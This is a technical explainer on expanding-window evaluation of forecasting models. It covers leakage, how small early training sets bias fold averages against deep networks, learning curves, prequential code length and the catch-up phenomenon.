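# Expanding-window evaluation of deep models on time-ordered data, and the effect of small early training sets

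## How expanding-window evaluation works

Expanding-window evaluation tests predictive models on data that arrive in time order, such as prices, electricity demand or weekly sales. The tester trains a model on the first stretch of data, scores its predictions on the next stretch, adds that stretch to the training data, and repeats the process until the data run out. Each round of training and testing is a fold. Forecasters, econometricians and machine learning researchers all use the method, often under different names. They usually report only the fold average, which is the mean test score over all folds.

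Expanding-window evaluation copies the way people use forecasting models. A retailer forecasting next month's sales can train a model only on the months so far, using all of them, and a month later has one more month of data. The drawback is that the first folds train on very little data. This matters most for deep networks, which have many layers of adjustable weights and usually need far more data than a simple statistical model to predict well.

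### Why the data stay in order

The standard test elsewhere in machine learning is k-fold cross-validation. The tester shuffles the examples, divides them into (say) five equal parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served once as the test set. This is valid for unrelated examples, such as photographs of different animals, and it uses every example for both training and testing. In a time series, shuffling puts training examples on both sides of nearly every test example, so the model predicts Tuesday after learning from Monday and Wednesday. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, note that the task then becomes filling in missing values rather than forecasting. This use of information from after the moment of prediction is called look-ahead leakage.

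Shuffled cross-validation can greatly overstate how well a model predicts. Li (2026) demonstrates this in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* with 3,000 independent random returns. The model predicted the sum of the next 20 returns from four moving averages of past returns, by finding the training example with the most similar inputs and copying its label. Past returns carry no information about future ones here, so the true correlation between predictions and outcomes is zero, yet shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave 0.32. Adjacent time points share 19 of the 20 returns in their labels and have nearly identical moving averages. The most similar training example therefore tends to be a close neighbour in time, with a label close to the right answer.

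Li then kept the model from using training examples near each test point. Excluding two steps on either side reduced the correlation to 0.13, and excluding ten reduced it to 0.012. With sixteen or more, it was about zero. Splitting the series into five contiguous blocks reduced the correlation to 0.004, even though the model still trained on later data, because only points near the edge of a block had close neighbours in the training set.

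Even with unbroken test blocks, information from the future can leak into training if the process drifts. A model trained on 2021 and tested on 2019 has seen conditions that nobody could have known in 2019, and leaving a margin around the test block does not fix this. However, Hewamalage and colleagues accept ordinary k-fold cross-validation for models that predict the next value from a fixed number of past values, provided the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time) and the model's errors show no leftover correlation. They even prefer it for short series, since the first folds of a time-ordered test would be too small.

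### The procedure on ten blocks

Take a series and cut it into ten equal blocks, $B_1$ to $B_{10}$, in time order.

1. Train a model on block 1 and score it on block 2.
2. Train a new model on blocks 1 and 2 and score it on block 3.
3. Go on in the same way, so that fold $k$ trains on blocks 1 to $k$ and tests on block $k+1$.
4. Stop after fold 9, which trains on blocks 1 to 9 and tests on block 10, and average the nine scores.

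Write $f_k$ for the model that comes out of training on blocks 1 to $k$, and $S(f, B)$ for the score of model $f$ on block $B$. The fold average is

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9} S(f_k, B_{k+1}).$$

Block 1 is used only for training. Each later block is the test set once, and all but the last then join the training set. The average weights all nine scores equally, although the ninth model is trained on nine times as much data as the first.

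The blocks need not be the same size. *Application of predictive machine learning in pen & paper RPG game design* (2025) applies the method to monsters from the role-playing game Pathfinder. The first block holds every monster from the launch of the game's second edition. Each later block holds at least 100 newer monsters, and those published on the same day always stay together. This imitates designing the next book based on the books already published.

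The score $S$ can be any measure of quality. For forecasts of a number it is usually some average of the errors. For forecasts of a class (will the price go up, go down or stay put?) most studies use precision, recall and F1. Precision for a class is the share of the model's predictions of that class that turn out right. Recall is the share of the true cases of that class that the model finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

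$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

With several classes, F1 can be macro- or micro-averaged. Macro F1 is the mean of the per-class scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 pools the predictions across classes, and it equals ordinary accuracy when each example has exactly one class. Suppose a price can rise, fall or stay the same, and it stays the same 80% of the time. A model that always predicts "no change" has a micro F1 of 0.80 but a macro F1 of about 0.30, because it scores 0.89 on the common class and zero on the other two. *Temporal Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (T-KAN) for High-Frequency Limit Order Book Forecasting* (2026) gives this imbalance as the reason for using macro F1 on limit order books, the running lists of unfilled buy and sell orders for a share.

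Networks minimise cross-entropy rather than training directly on F1, because F1 moves in jumps as single predictions flip. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the class that occurred. The loss for one prediction is 0.11 if the model gave the right class a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. A network may therefore train on one measure and be evaluated on another. For example, *Deep Adaptive Input Normalization for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) trains its networks on cross-entropy and reports the mean and standard deviation of macro F1 over nine folds.

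### The rolling window and the single split

Two other procedures also train only on data earlier than the test data. One is rolling-window evaluation, which keeps the training set the same length in every fold. With a window of five blocks, the first fold trains on blocks 1 to 5 and tests on block 6, the second trains on blocks 2 to 6 and tests on block 7, and the fifth trains on blocks 5 to 9 and tests on block 10. Dropping the oldest block each time helps when old data no longer resemble new data, but it discards useful data when they still do.

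With a single chronological split, the tester trains and tests the model once. For example, they might train on blocks 1 to 7 and test on blocks 8 to 10, without retraining between test blocks.

| Procedure on ten blocks | Blocks in each training set | Blocks tested | Trainings | Blocks processed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding window, from 1 block | 1, rising to 9 | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| Rolling window of 5 blocks | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
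| Single split, 7 and 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The last column is a rough guide to the compute needed, if the compute for a training run grows in proportion to the amount of data. It leaves out tuning, which can multiply the figures in all three rows.

There is a trade here that no cleverness in the design gets around. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest training set in any fold, as a share of the series, and $\beta$ the share of the series that the tests cover. Li proves that every procedure that trains only on the past obeys

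$$\alpha + \beta \leq 1.$$

If the tests cover a share $\beta$ of the series, the earliest test point comes no later than $1-\beta$ of the way through. The fold that tests this point may train only on earlier data, which is at most $1-\beta$ of the series. A long test record therefore requires a small first training set, whatever the data or the model. All three rows of the table are exactly at this limit, with the first training share and the test share adding up to 1 (0.1 + 0.9, 0.5 + 0.5 and 0.7 + 0.3).

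A single split is an expanding-window evaluation with one fold. A tester who first trains on seven blocks and then retrains before blocks 9 and 10 has the same test data and the same smallest training set as in the single split. This requires two more trainings, but the later models have more data to learn from.

### Choices that change the result

The size of the initial training window varies widely in practice. *NeuralProphet* (Triebe, Hewamalage and colleagues, 2021) starts with 70% of each series and adds 5% of the series per fold, so the fifth fold trains on 90%. Each test set covers the next 10%, so neighbouring test sets overlap by half and all five together cover the last 30%. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das, 2026) starts with 1,044 business days, about four of its 47 years of data, and adds five days at a time.

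The first training set's share of the data can be misleading, though. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), a study of the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars, has a test period of 18 months and a first training set that covers 84% of the record but contains only 95 monthly observations. Li writes that in the usual versions of the method "early folds starve", while Hewamalage and colleagues say this is not a problem when the series is long. Both can be right, because a network needs enough examples, whatever share of the series they make up.

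Refitting means training the model again after new data join the training set. The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and only feed in the newest observations as inputs. In a 2000 review of forecast testing, Leonard Tashman called refitting "recalibration" and the alternative "updating." The exchange-rate study refits the model before every monthly forecast. NeuralProphet's test refits the model five times in all, and within each test set the model steps forward one observation at a time with its weights fixed.

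Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested how refitting less often affects ten models, each trained on all the series in a dataset together. The study used two sets of retail sales data: 28,298 daily series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. On the daily data, the schedules ranged from refitting every week to not refitting for a whole year. Apart from CatBoost, a tree-based model, the error of the point forecasts hardly changed, and even with no refitting the loss in accuracy stayed under 5%. On the Walmart data, however, forecasts of the range of likely outcomes got worse as refits became less frequent. In a companion paper on averaging several models, *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) found that refitting every 14 days instead of every 7 cut computing time by about a third.

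This is good evidence for skipping refits once a model has plenty of data. Zanotti's models had at least two years of daily sales for every Walmart series before the first test, and Zanotti attributes the result to the fairly stable demand in both data sets. The result has little bearing on a fold that trains on a tenth of a single series. The next tenth doubles the training data, and the model can learn from it only through a refit.

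**Validation data.** Deep networks learn in repeated passes over the training set, and after too many passes they start to memorise it. Testers usually guard against this with early stopping, which means setting some data aside and halting training when the error on those data stops falling. They also use these validation data to tune settings such as the number of layers or the size of the training steps. The validation data must come before the test block, so they are usually the last part of each training set.

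That leaves the early folds with even less training data. If the tester sets aside the last fifth, fold 1 in the ten-block example fits its weights on 0.8 of a block and decides when to stop on 0.2 of a block, which may be too little for that decision. Fold 9 has 7.2 blocks for fitting and 1.8 for deciding when to stop. A validation period of one whole block would leave fold 1 with nothing to train on. Some testers retrain on the full training set after choosing the number of passes, which recovers the data but doubles the number of training runs. Even Zanotti's large study lost data to validation. It needed a validation period four times as long as the forecast horizon on the Walmart data, which excluded the shorter series and reduced the total from 30,490 to 28,298.

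Retuning the model for every fold takes a lot of compute, so many studies tune less often. Singh and colleagues divide their 47 years of data into long periods, choose the settings on the first training window of each period, and reuse them for the rest of that period. In the expanding version, the first window is the smallest of the period, so settings that suit a small training set, such as a small network, stay in use as the data grow.

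Choosing settings by their score on the test blocks is worse, because the best score may be partly due to luck. According to Li, if each score carries random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ settings looks better than it is by up to about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, or about $3\sigma$ for 100 settings. Li's remedy is to tune on an inner portion of the data and confirm the result on later data that wasn't used to make any choice.

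**A gap before the test block.** Labels often become known only after a delay. If the model predicts the return over the next 20 days, the label of the last training day depends on prices inside the test block. The tester has to drop the training examples whose labels were still unknown when the test began, which leaves a gap about as long as the label horizon. The gap is the same length in every fold, so it removes a larger share of the smaller, early training sets. With blocks of 100 observations and a horizon of 20, it removes about a fifth of the training set in fold 1 and about 2% in fold 9.

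*Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales* (2026) uses expanding-window evaluation over thirteen consecutive test weeks, with the training data ending 384 time steps (about 96 hours) before each week. The model can use measurements from this gap as inputs to its first prediction, but their labels are excluded from training. The first training set is not small, because the record begins thirteen months before the first test week.

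Recurrent networks such as the LSTM, a common type for sequences, learn from short windows of past values, each paired with the value to predict. If the tester builds these windows before splitting the data, some windows contain values from both sides of the split, which is another way for data to leak across it. Splitting first avoids the problem. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compares the two orders and finds that short input windows and long lags raise the risk of leakage.

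### Normalising without looking ahead

Networks train better when their inputs have a similar scale, so researchers normalise the data first. Two common methods are the z-score, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and min-max scaling, which maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1. Computing these statistics from the whole series is convenient, but it leaks information from the test period into training.

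Suppose a price moves between 80 and 100 in the training period and climbs to 120 in the test period. Min-max scaling over the whole series maps 80 to 0 and 120 to 1, so the training data lie between 0 and 0.5 and the test data between 0.5 and 1. The training data leave the upper half of the scale empty because the price rises later, so the scaling leaks information about the test period. Scaling with the training period alone would map 120 to 2, far outside the range of the training data. The network would face this difficulty in real use, but the leak hides it during evaluation.

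Scaling the data once, with statistics from all ten blocks, leaks the most future information in the early folds. Nine tenths of the data behind those statistics come after the training set in fold 1, compared with one tenth in fold 9. This may inflate the scores of the folds with the least training data. The correct procedure is to recompute the statistics in each fold from its training set only. Hewamalage and colleagues extend the rule to smoothing, to splitting a series into trend and season, and to any summary feature that draws on the whole series.

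Normalisation statistics can also come from a moving window. *DeepLOB* (2018), a study of a deep network for order books, normalises each day of its London Stock Exchange data with the mean and standard deviation of the previous five days, separately for each share. This uses no future data, and the scale adjusts when price levels shift.

### One procedure, many names

The terminology is inconsistent, and a reader who relies on the label will sometimes get the procedure wrong. Expanding-window evaluation is also called growing-window evaluation, and econometricians call it a recursive scheme. "Anchored" means that the start of the training set stays fixed. *Benchmark Dataset for Mid-Price Forecasting of Limit Order Book Data* (2017) uses "anchored forward cross-validation" for the nine-fold test on its ten days of data, and *Machine Learning for Forecasting Mid Price Movement using Limit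 Order Book Data* (2018) uses "anchored walk forward" for the same thing.

"Walk-forward" without "anchored" is ambiguous, since Li applies it to both expanding and rolling windows. "Rolling origin" causes the most confusion. The origin is the last observation before the forecast begins, and it moves forward whether the window expands or rolls. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) uses the term for both growing and constant-size training sets, and uses "fixed origin" for a single split. So a "rolling origin" study may well have an expanding window. Zanotti's paper on ensembles describes its expanding window under the heading "Rolling window evaluation".

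A widely used R package calls this method "time series cross-validation". R Documentation's *Time series cross-validation* defines it through a rolling origin, with a window that expands unless the user sets a fixed length. Triebe and colleagues consider the name unfortunate because, in their account, it refers to the inner part of a test like theirs, where the model steps forward one observation at a time with its weights frozen, and readers may confuse that part with the outer loop of refits. They call the outer loop an "expanding origin backtest" and consider it closer to k-fold cross-validation. Research on data streams uses the term "prequential evaluation" for scoring each new observation before the model trains on it.

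When a scheme's name is ambiguous, the dates of its training sets show which kind it is. If every training set starts on the same date, the window is expanding. If the start date moves forward with the test period, the window is rolling.

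## What the fold average measures

In the ten-block example, the nine scores come from nine models, each trained on a different amount of data. The fold average therefore measures a method's performance across a range of training sizes. If a method improves with more data, the average understates its performance at full training size, and the gap is larger when the improvement is steeper. From here on, the score is an error or a loss, so lower is better.

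### The learning curve

A learning curve gives a model's test error as a function of the size of its training set. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average: draw many training sets of $n$ examples, train on each one, measure the error on new data, and take the mean. Researchers commonly fit the result with a power law plus a constant:

$$e(n) = e_\infty + A\,n^{-a}.$$

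Here $e_\infty$ is the error that remains however much data the model gets. The other term is the excess error from having only $n$ examples. The constant $A$ sets the size of the excess, and the exponent $a$ sets how fast it shrinks as $n$ grows. Doubling the data halves the excess when $a = 1$ but removes only 19% of it when $a = 0.3$.

The power law fits many, but not all, measured curves. In a study of decision trees on 121 datasets, which Viering and Loog review, some simple formula fitted well in 86 cases, with an exponential fitting best in 64 of these and the power law in only 13. For deep networks, Hestness and colleagues (2017) found power laws across several orders of magnitude in translation, language modelling, and image and speech recognition, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Viering and Loog call the power law only "a good candidate" because such studies rarely tested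 other formulas.

The fit is worst at small training sizes, where a network may do little better than chance. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) reports power laws for most of its networks and repeats the warning about small training sets. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) also reports curves whose exponent changes at some training size, and describes extrapolation from the first part of a curve as an open problem. The early folds of an expanding-window evaluation use training sizes at which the fit is unreliable, so the formula is better for showing the direction of the effect than for correcting a published score.

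A power law gives a rough idea of how much the small early training sets raise the fold average. Suppose excess error is proportional to $n^{-a}$, where $n$ is the training set size. Over nine folds that train on one to nine equal blocks, the average excess error is then 1.29 times the excess in the last fold if $a = 0.3$, 1.57 times if $a = 0.5$, and 2.83 times if $a = 1$.

### The parts of a fold's score

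The learning curve is only one of the things that change from fold to fold. For fold $k$, with $n_k$ training examples, the score is roughly

$$S_k = e(n_k) + d_k + g_k + \varepsilon_k.$$

- $e(n_k)$ is the learning curve at that fold's training size.
- $d_k$ is the difficulty of the test period. A turbulent month on a stock market is hard for every model.
- $g_k$ is the effect of drift, meaning the extra error that arises when the test period follows different patterns from the training data.
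- $\varepsilon_k$ is noise, which comes from the limited number of test examples, the random starting weights of a network and the accidents of one particular training set.

Averaging over $K$ folds gives

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e(n_k) + \bar{d} + \bar{g} + \bar{\varepsilon}.$$

With enough folds, the difficulty and the noise may average out, but the first term does not equal $e(n_K)$, the error at the largest training size, unless the learning curve is flat.

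Fold scores plotted in order reflect both training size and date, so the plot is not a pure learning curve, even though it looks like one. Fold 7 always trains on seven blocks and tests on block 8, so its score alone cannot separate the two effects. Comparing two models on the same folds removes most of the effect of test-period difficulty. Drift may still affect the difference between their scores, because old patterns may mislead one model more than the other.

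Expanding-window evaluation also has only one training set of each size, and each set contains all the smaller ones. If block 1 happens to include a market crash, every fold's training data includes it, so averaging over folds does not remove its effect.

### A reversed ranking on ten blocks

An invented example shows how much the first term can matter. Let $n$ count training blocks, and suppose that a deep model and a simple model have the learning curves

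$$e_{\text{deep}}(n) = 0.40 + \frac{0.45}{n}, \qquad e_{\text{simple}}(n) = 0.50 + \frac{0.05}{n}.$$

All test blocks are equally hard, and there is no drift or noise.

| Training blocks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep model | 0.850 | 0.625 | 0.550 | 0.513 | 0.490 | 0.475 | 0.464 | 0.456 | 0.450 | 0.541 |
| Simple model | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.517 | 0.513 | 0.510 | 0.508 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.516 |

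The curves cross at four blocks. The simple model has the better fold average, 0.516 against 0.541, although the deep model wins each of the last five folds and ends ahead, at 0.450 against 0.506. Fold 1 alone accounts for the simple model's better average. The deep model loses that fold by 0.30, which adds 0.033 to the difference between the averages, more than the total difference of 0.026. Without fold 1, the deep model has the better average, 0.503 against 0.511. A single chronological split that trains on seven blocks also favours the deep model, 0.464 against 0.507.

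The deep model scores better than the simple model on each fold from fold 5 onwards, but with blocks of the same size, its fold average would only become better once the series was long enough for 13 folds.

Suppose the last three test blocks fall in a turbulent period that adds 0.10 to every loss. Both averages rise by 0.033, and the ranking stays the same. But the deep model's loss rises from 0.475 in fold 6 to 0.564 in fold 7. Someone reading the fold losses as a learning curve would wrongly conclude that the seventh block of training data harmed the model.

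Outside time series, machine learning researchers call this kind of average the area under the learning curve. Viering and Loog object that it makes the "curious assumption that all sample sizes are equally likely" and cannot distinguish between two methods whose curves cross. Crossings are common. In the comparison Viering and Loog find most convincing, the curves of logistic regression and decision trees crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with the more complex trees better at large sizes. In another comparison, the curves of naive Bayes and logistic regression crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. Viering and Loog also cite two papers that suggest curves do not cross. According to the study of logistic regression and decision trees, the datasets in one of these papers may have been too small to reach the crossing point. The other paper covers only deep learning.

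Crossing learning curves also make methods that deliberately use small training sets less reliable. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, tested successive halving, which trains every candidate on a little data, drops the worst, and trains the rest on more. It almost always found the best or second-best model in a group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in a group whose curves often crossed.

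### Why deep networks tend to have steep curves

A linear model with ten inputs has eleven parameters to estimate, while a network may have millions. By a classical result of Amari and Murata, described by Viering and Loog, a model with $d$ parameters trained on $n$ examples has an expected log loss of about $H_0 + d/(2n)$ when $n$ is large. Here $H_0$ is the lowest loss possible, so the excess loss is proportional to the number of parameters. In the invented example, the deep model's curve is nine times as steep as the simple model's, as if it had nine times as many parameters.

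Real networks don't follow this law exactly, since training methods such as early stopping keep them from using their full capacity. A larger network can be better from the start. *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) compares image classifiers at every point in a growing dataset. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a 101-layer network had the advantage from the start. On the smaller CIFAR-100, making a network narrower hurt performance throughout. These comparisons are between networks, so they don't show that a network beats a linear model on a few hundred observations.

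Early models often get fewer training steps because testers often fix the number of epochs, or passes through the training set, and a network adjusts its weights after each small batch of examples. With 50 epochs and batches of 50, a training set of 1,000 examples gives 1,000 adjustments, and one of 9,000 gives 9,000. The early model may have stopped training too soon. Its poor score then reflects the training settings as much as the lack of data, and more epochs in the early folds could fix part of the problem. Batch size can also interact with training size, and Yan and colleagues traced several bumps in the learning curves of small networks to batch size.

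In the early folds, early stopping relies on very few validation examples. If a validation set has 20 examples and the model is right about half the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 11 percentage points. With 180 examples, it is under 4 points. The stopping point in an early fold is therefore close to random, and training may end far too early or far too late.

The best network size, learning rate and amount of regularisation (measures that limit how much a model fits noise) depend on the size of the training set. Viering and Loog warn that tuning once and reusing the settings at every size distorts the whole learning curve. A tester who tunes on the full training period, or copies settings from a paper that used more data, worsens results on the early folds. According to Viering and Loog, Hestness and colleagues had to retune their networks at each training size to obtain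 clean power laws.

When the score is log loss, overconfidence makes the early scores even worse, because a network that has memorised a small training set often gives its wrong answers very high probabilities. Bornschein and colleagues reduce this overconfidence by setting aside a tenth of the data to adjust how spread out the predicted probabilities are, and report that this works surprisingly well for large networks on small datasets. They also found that on CIFAR-100, networks that continued training as data arrived ended up less accurate than networks trained from scratch on the same data. Starting each fold from the previous fold's weights saves time, but it may therefore understate a network's performance even in the last fold.

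### When more data makes a model worse

Error usually falls as the training set grows, but not always. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) identifies cases where a larger training set makes performance worse even on average over all possible training sets, and *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) collects many more.

In sample-wise double descent, or peaking, the test error falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the training set grows. In some linear classifiers, the peak comes when there are about as many training examples as input features. At that point the model can only just fit the training data exactly, so it fits the noise as well and its weights become extreme. More examples then constrain the weights. If one fold of an expanding-window evaluation fell on the peak, its score would be bad for a reason unrelated to the test period.

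Yan and colleagues trained 28 learning methods on 265 tabular classification datasets, using four times as many training sizes as an earlier database. On a curated subset of 72 datasets, 14.3% of the learning curves either got significantly worse at some point as training data was added or broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns. The rate was 27.9% for a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, and below 4% for ensembles of decision trees. Rescaling the inputs to mean zero and standard deviation one largely fixed the problem for the perceptron. The researchers used default settings throughout, and their statistical test could give false positives in up to 5% of cases, so the rate for a well-tuned network is probably lower.

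Drift is the more likely cause in a time series. Suppose a series fluctuates around 0 for five blocks and around 1 from block 6 onwards, and a model forecasts the mean of its training data. After nine blocks that mean is about 4/9, so the forecast for block 10 is too low by about 0.56. A rolling window of the last three blocks would have a mean of about 1, which is correct.

More data can also lead a flexible model to learn patterns that don't hold on new data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to sort images of handwritten digits into small and large ones. Each image's colour and watermark were linked to its label, but only within particular groups of images. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on the shape of the digit, which predicts the label in every group. With more data, they learned the watermarks,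 so they scored better on familiar groups but failed on new ones. The images are artificial, but a forecasting model could similarly learn a detail of one market period that is absent from the next.

### Prequential evaluation and code length

In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a forecasting method by a sequence of predictions, each made before the outcome arrives. He called this the prequential approach, from "predictive" and "sequential". If the method gives probabilities, the usual score is the sum of the log losses:

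$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_i(y_i),$$

where $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the model, after training on the first $i-1$ observations, gave to the outcome $y_i$. Each term is one point on the model's learning curve, measured in log loss, so the sum is the area under the curve.

The sum also has a meaning in data compression. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome with probability $p$, so less likely outcomes take more bits. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels of a set of photographs that both already have. They agree on a network and a way of training it. Alice encodes the first label using the untrained network's probabilities, Bob decodes it, and both train their copies on it before the next label. Bob ends up with all the labels and an identical trained network, without receiving any weights. The total number of bits Alice sends is the prequential code length.

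In an expanding-window evaluation, researchers retrain a deep network only at the boundaries between blocks, because retraining after every label would take too much computation. If the blocks are equal in size and the score is log loss, the fold average is the code length of the tested blocks divided by the number of labels in them. The full code length also includes the first block, which the evaluation does not test and where the learning curve is usually steepest.

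Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, computed the number of bits needed to encode the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 photographs in ten classes. Guessing each class with equal probability takes 3.32 bits per label, or 166 kilobits in all. They retrained from scratch at 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 40,960 photographs, and used each trained network to predict the next block of labels. Their best network, with 13 convolutional layers, needed 45.3 kilobits and reached 93.3% accuracy on separate test data. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the best network needed 4.1 kilobits, compared with 199 for guessing.

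On the first blocks of CIFAR-10, the network's log loss was higher than that of uniform guessing, because the network was overconfident after training on only a few images. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, for example, the loss is 6.6 bits, twice that of a uniform guess. The loss per label fell below that of guessing after about 1,000 images, but the cumulative loss did so only after 5,000. For a network with a single very wide hidden layer, the total loss over the first 10,000 labels was higher than it would have been with guessing.

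Bornschein and colleagues compressed the CIFAR-10 labels to about 32 kilobits by updating a similar network continuously while it revisited old examples, and by correcting its overconfidence. They shuffled the photographs, which removes drift and makes every period equally hard, so their results also cleanly measure the gap between the average error and the error at the end of the curve. The network misclassified about 6,600 of the 50,000 photographs as they arrived, or 13%. By the end, its error on separate test data was 5.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of photographs in 100 classes, the same type of network had an error of 46% along the way and 32% at the end. The average error was thus more than twice the final error on CIFAR-10 and nearly one and a half times the final error on CIFAR-100, even though the networks had 50,000 examples and careful tuning.

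Several papers from 2026 study this gap directly. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define the excess description length as

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n \cdot L_{\text{test}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the log loss on example $i$ before the model trains on it and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the test loss of the final model. Divided by $n$, this is the average over the learning curve minus its end. Treating the losses in the invented example the same way gives 0.091 for the deep model and 0.010 for the simple one. Donoway and colleagues interpret the quantity as the amount of generalisable information that training has put into the model. They prove that it is at least zero on average if the examples are independent draws from one distribution and no training step makes the expected loss worse. Time series with drift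 break the first condition.

Two of their results help in reading a fold average. First, if the labels are random, there is nothing to learn and the excess is about zero. A series with almost no predictable signal should likewise have a nearly flat curve, provided the model doesn't overfit. Second, the excess depends on the training method as well as the model. A high learning rate may give a lower final loss but worse predictions along the way, so when comparing two ways of training the same network, a fold average can favor the wrong one for someone who needs only the final network.

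Marty and colleagues use the area above the final loss as a measure of complexity, so a simple model is one that learns its task from few examples. In their theory, a model's total loss is this area plus the final loss multiplied by the number of examples. A more complex model becomes worthwhile when there are enough examples for its lower final loss to make up for its larger area. They used the theory to predict the training sizes at which their networks would switch from one image feature to another, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes.

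Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, subtract the final model's training loss instead of its test loss, and call the result the prequential regret. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. A network that learned slowly in the early blocks therefore tended to overfit more at the end. This gives the early folds some diagnostic value, but only among networks of one family on images. The regret also doesn't identify the most accurate model, because a network that fits nothing can have a small generalisation gap and a high test error.

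### The catch-up phenomenon

van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, show how long an early deficit can hide the better model. They compared two models that predict the next character in Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. The simple model used only the previous character, and the richer one used the previous two. The richer model has many more probabilities to learn, since most pairs of characters are rare, and it predicted worse for about the first 100,000 characters. By then it was 40,000 bits behind.

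From that point on the richer model predicted better, but its total did not catch up until about 310,000 characters. For more than 200,000 characters, the simple model had the better running total despite predicting worse. Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon. It also affects Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by their performance on all the data so far and therefore kept relying on the simple model until the totals met. The invented deep model shows the same effect on a smaller scale, since it needs 13 folds before its fold average is better.

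The switch distribution does not assume that one model is best at every sample size. It assigns a prior probability to whole sequences of models, such as "the simple model for the first 100,000 characters, then the richer one", and updates these probabilities as the data arrive. On the novel, it behaved like the simple model at first and moved to the richer one almost as soon as that became better. In the invented example, using the simple model for folds 1 to 3 and the deep model afterwards gives an average of 0.493, better than either model alone. The right switching point would not be known in advance, but a simple rule gives 0.496: use whichever model did better on the previous fold, and keep the current one after a tie. With noisy scores the rule would do less well, since a single fold could trigger a bad switch.

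Blier and Ollivier applied switching to their networks by choosing the best of four predictors for each block: guessing, a small network, and a large network trained in two ways. This cut the code length for CIFAR-10 from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits. Using only the large network and choosing how many epochs to train it in each block gave 34.9 kilobits. Almost a quarter of the original code length therefore came from training too long on too little data, which a tester could avoid without changing the network.

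Their method chooses the number of epochs by looking at the block it is about to encode. This is legitimate in compression because the sender can tell the receiver which of ten options it chose, using a few extra bits per block. In a forecasting evaluation, choosing this way would mean tuning on the test data. A forecaster has to choose the number of epochs using earlier data, and would gain less from the choice.

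### The whole curve or its end

Whether the fold average is the right measure depends on the use. A company that launches products often and must forecast each one from its first weeks of sales needs a method that learns from little data, which the early folds test. For someone who will use one method from the first day of a record to the last, the fold average measures the loss they will incur. The average also covers more periods than a single test block.

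The early part of the curve can show a difference between models that is not visible at the end. Bornschein and colleagues combined a red, a green and a blue handwritten digit in each image and used the red digit as the label. They trained networks on the red channel alone, on red and green, or on all three. After 100,000 training images, none performed clearly better on held-out images. But the code length strongly favoured the red-only network, by about 300 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Nearly all of that difference came from the first 2,000 images, when the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant channels.

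For a model that will be trained on all the data before use, the end of the curve matters. After ten blocks, the invented deep model would have a loss of 0.445 and the simple one 0.505, so the deep model's loss of 0.850 in fold 1 is irrelevant to that choice. The ranking of real networks can also reverse when early errors are counted. On ImageNet, a type of transformer misclassified 28.1% of test images after conventional training on the full dataset, and a 50-layer convolutional network misclassified 28.7%. When Bornschein and colleagues trained them on the images in sequence, the transformer made 588,000 errors along the way and the convolutional network 496,000. The reversal is weak because the final difference is small and the convolutional network had the better log loss under both methods.

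The score from the last fold alone is noisy because it comes from a single test block. Suppose that, in the invented example, the difference between the two models' scores in each fold has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Choosing the model that wins the last fold then gives the wrong model for deployment about 13% of the time. Averaging the last three folds reduces this to about 4%. Averaging all nine folds reduces the noise further but gives the wrong model about 94% of the time, because the early folds bias the average towards the simple model.

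Another option is to fit a learning curve to the fold scores and extrapolate it to the full training size. The evidence for this is not encouraging, even without drift. Yan and colleagues report that fitted formulas often do no better at choosing a model than taking the one with the best score at the largest size measured. Their fits had more than ten times the squared error on curves where performance dropped at some point as data was added. Viering and Loog recommend that benchmarks report results at several training sizes. An expanding-window evaluation already produces these, and publishing every fold's score alongside the average would let readers see where two curves cross.

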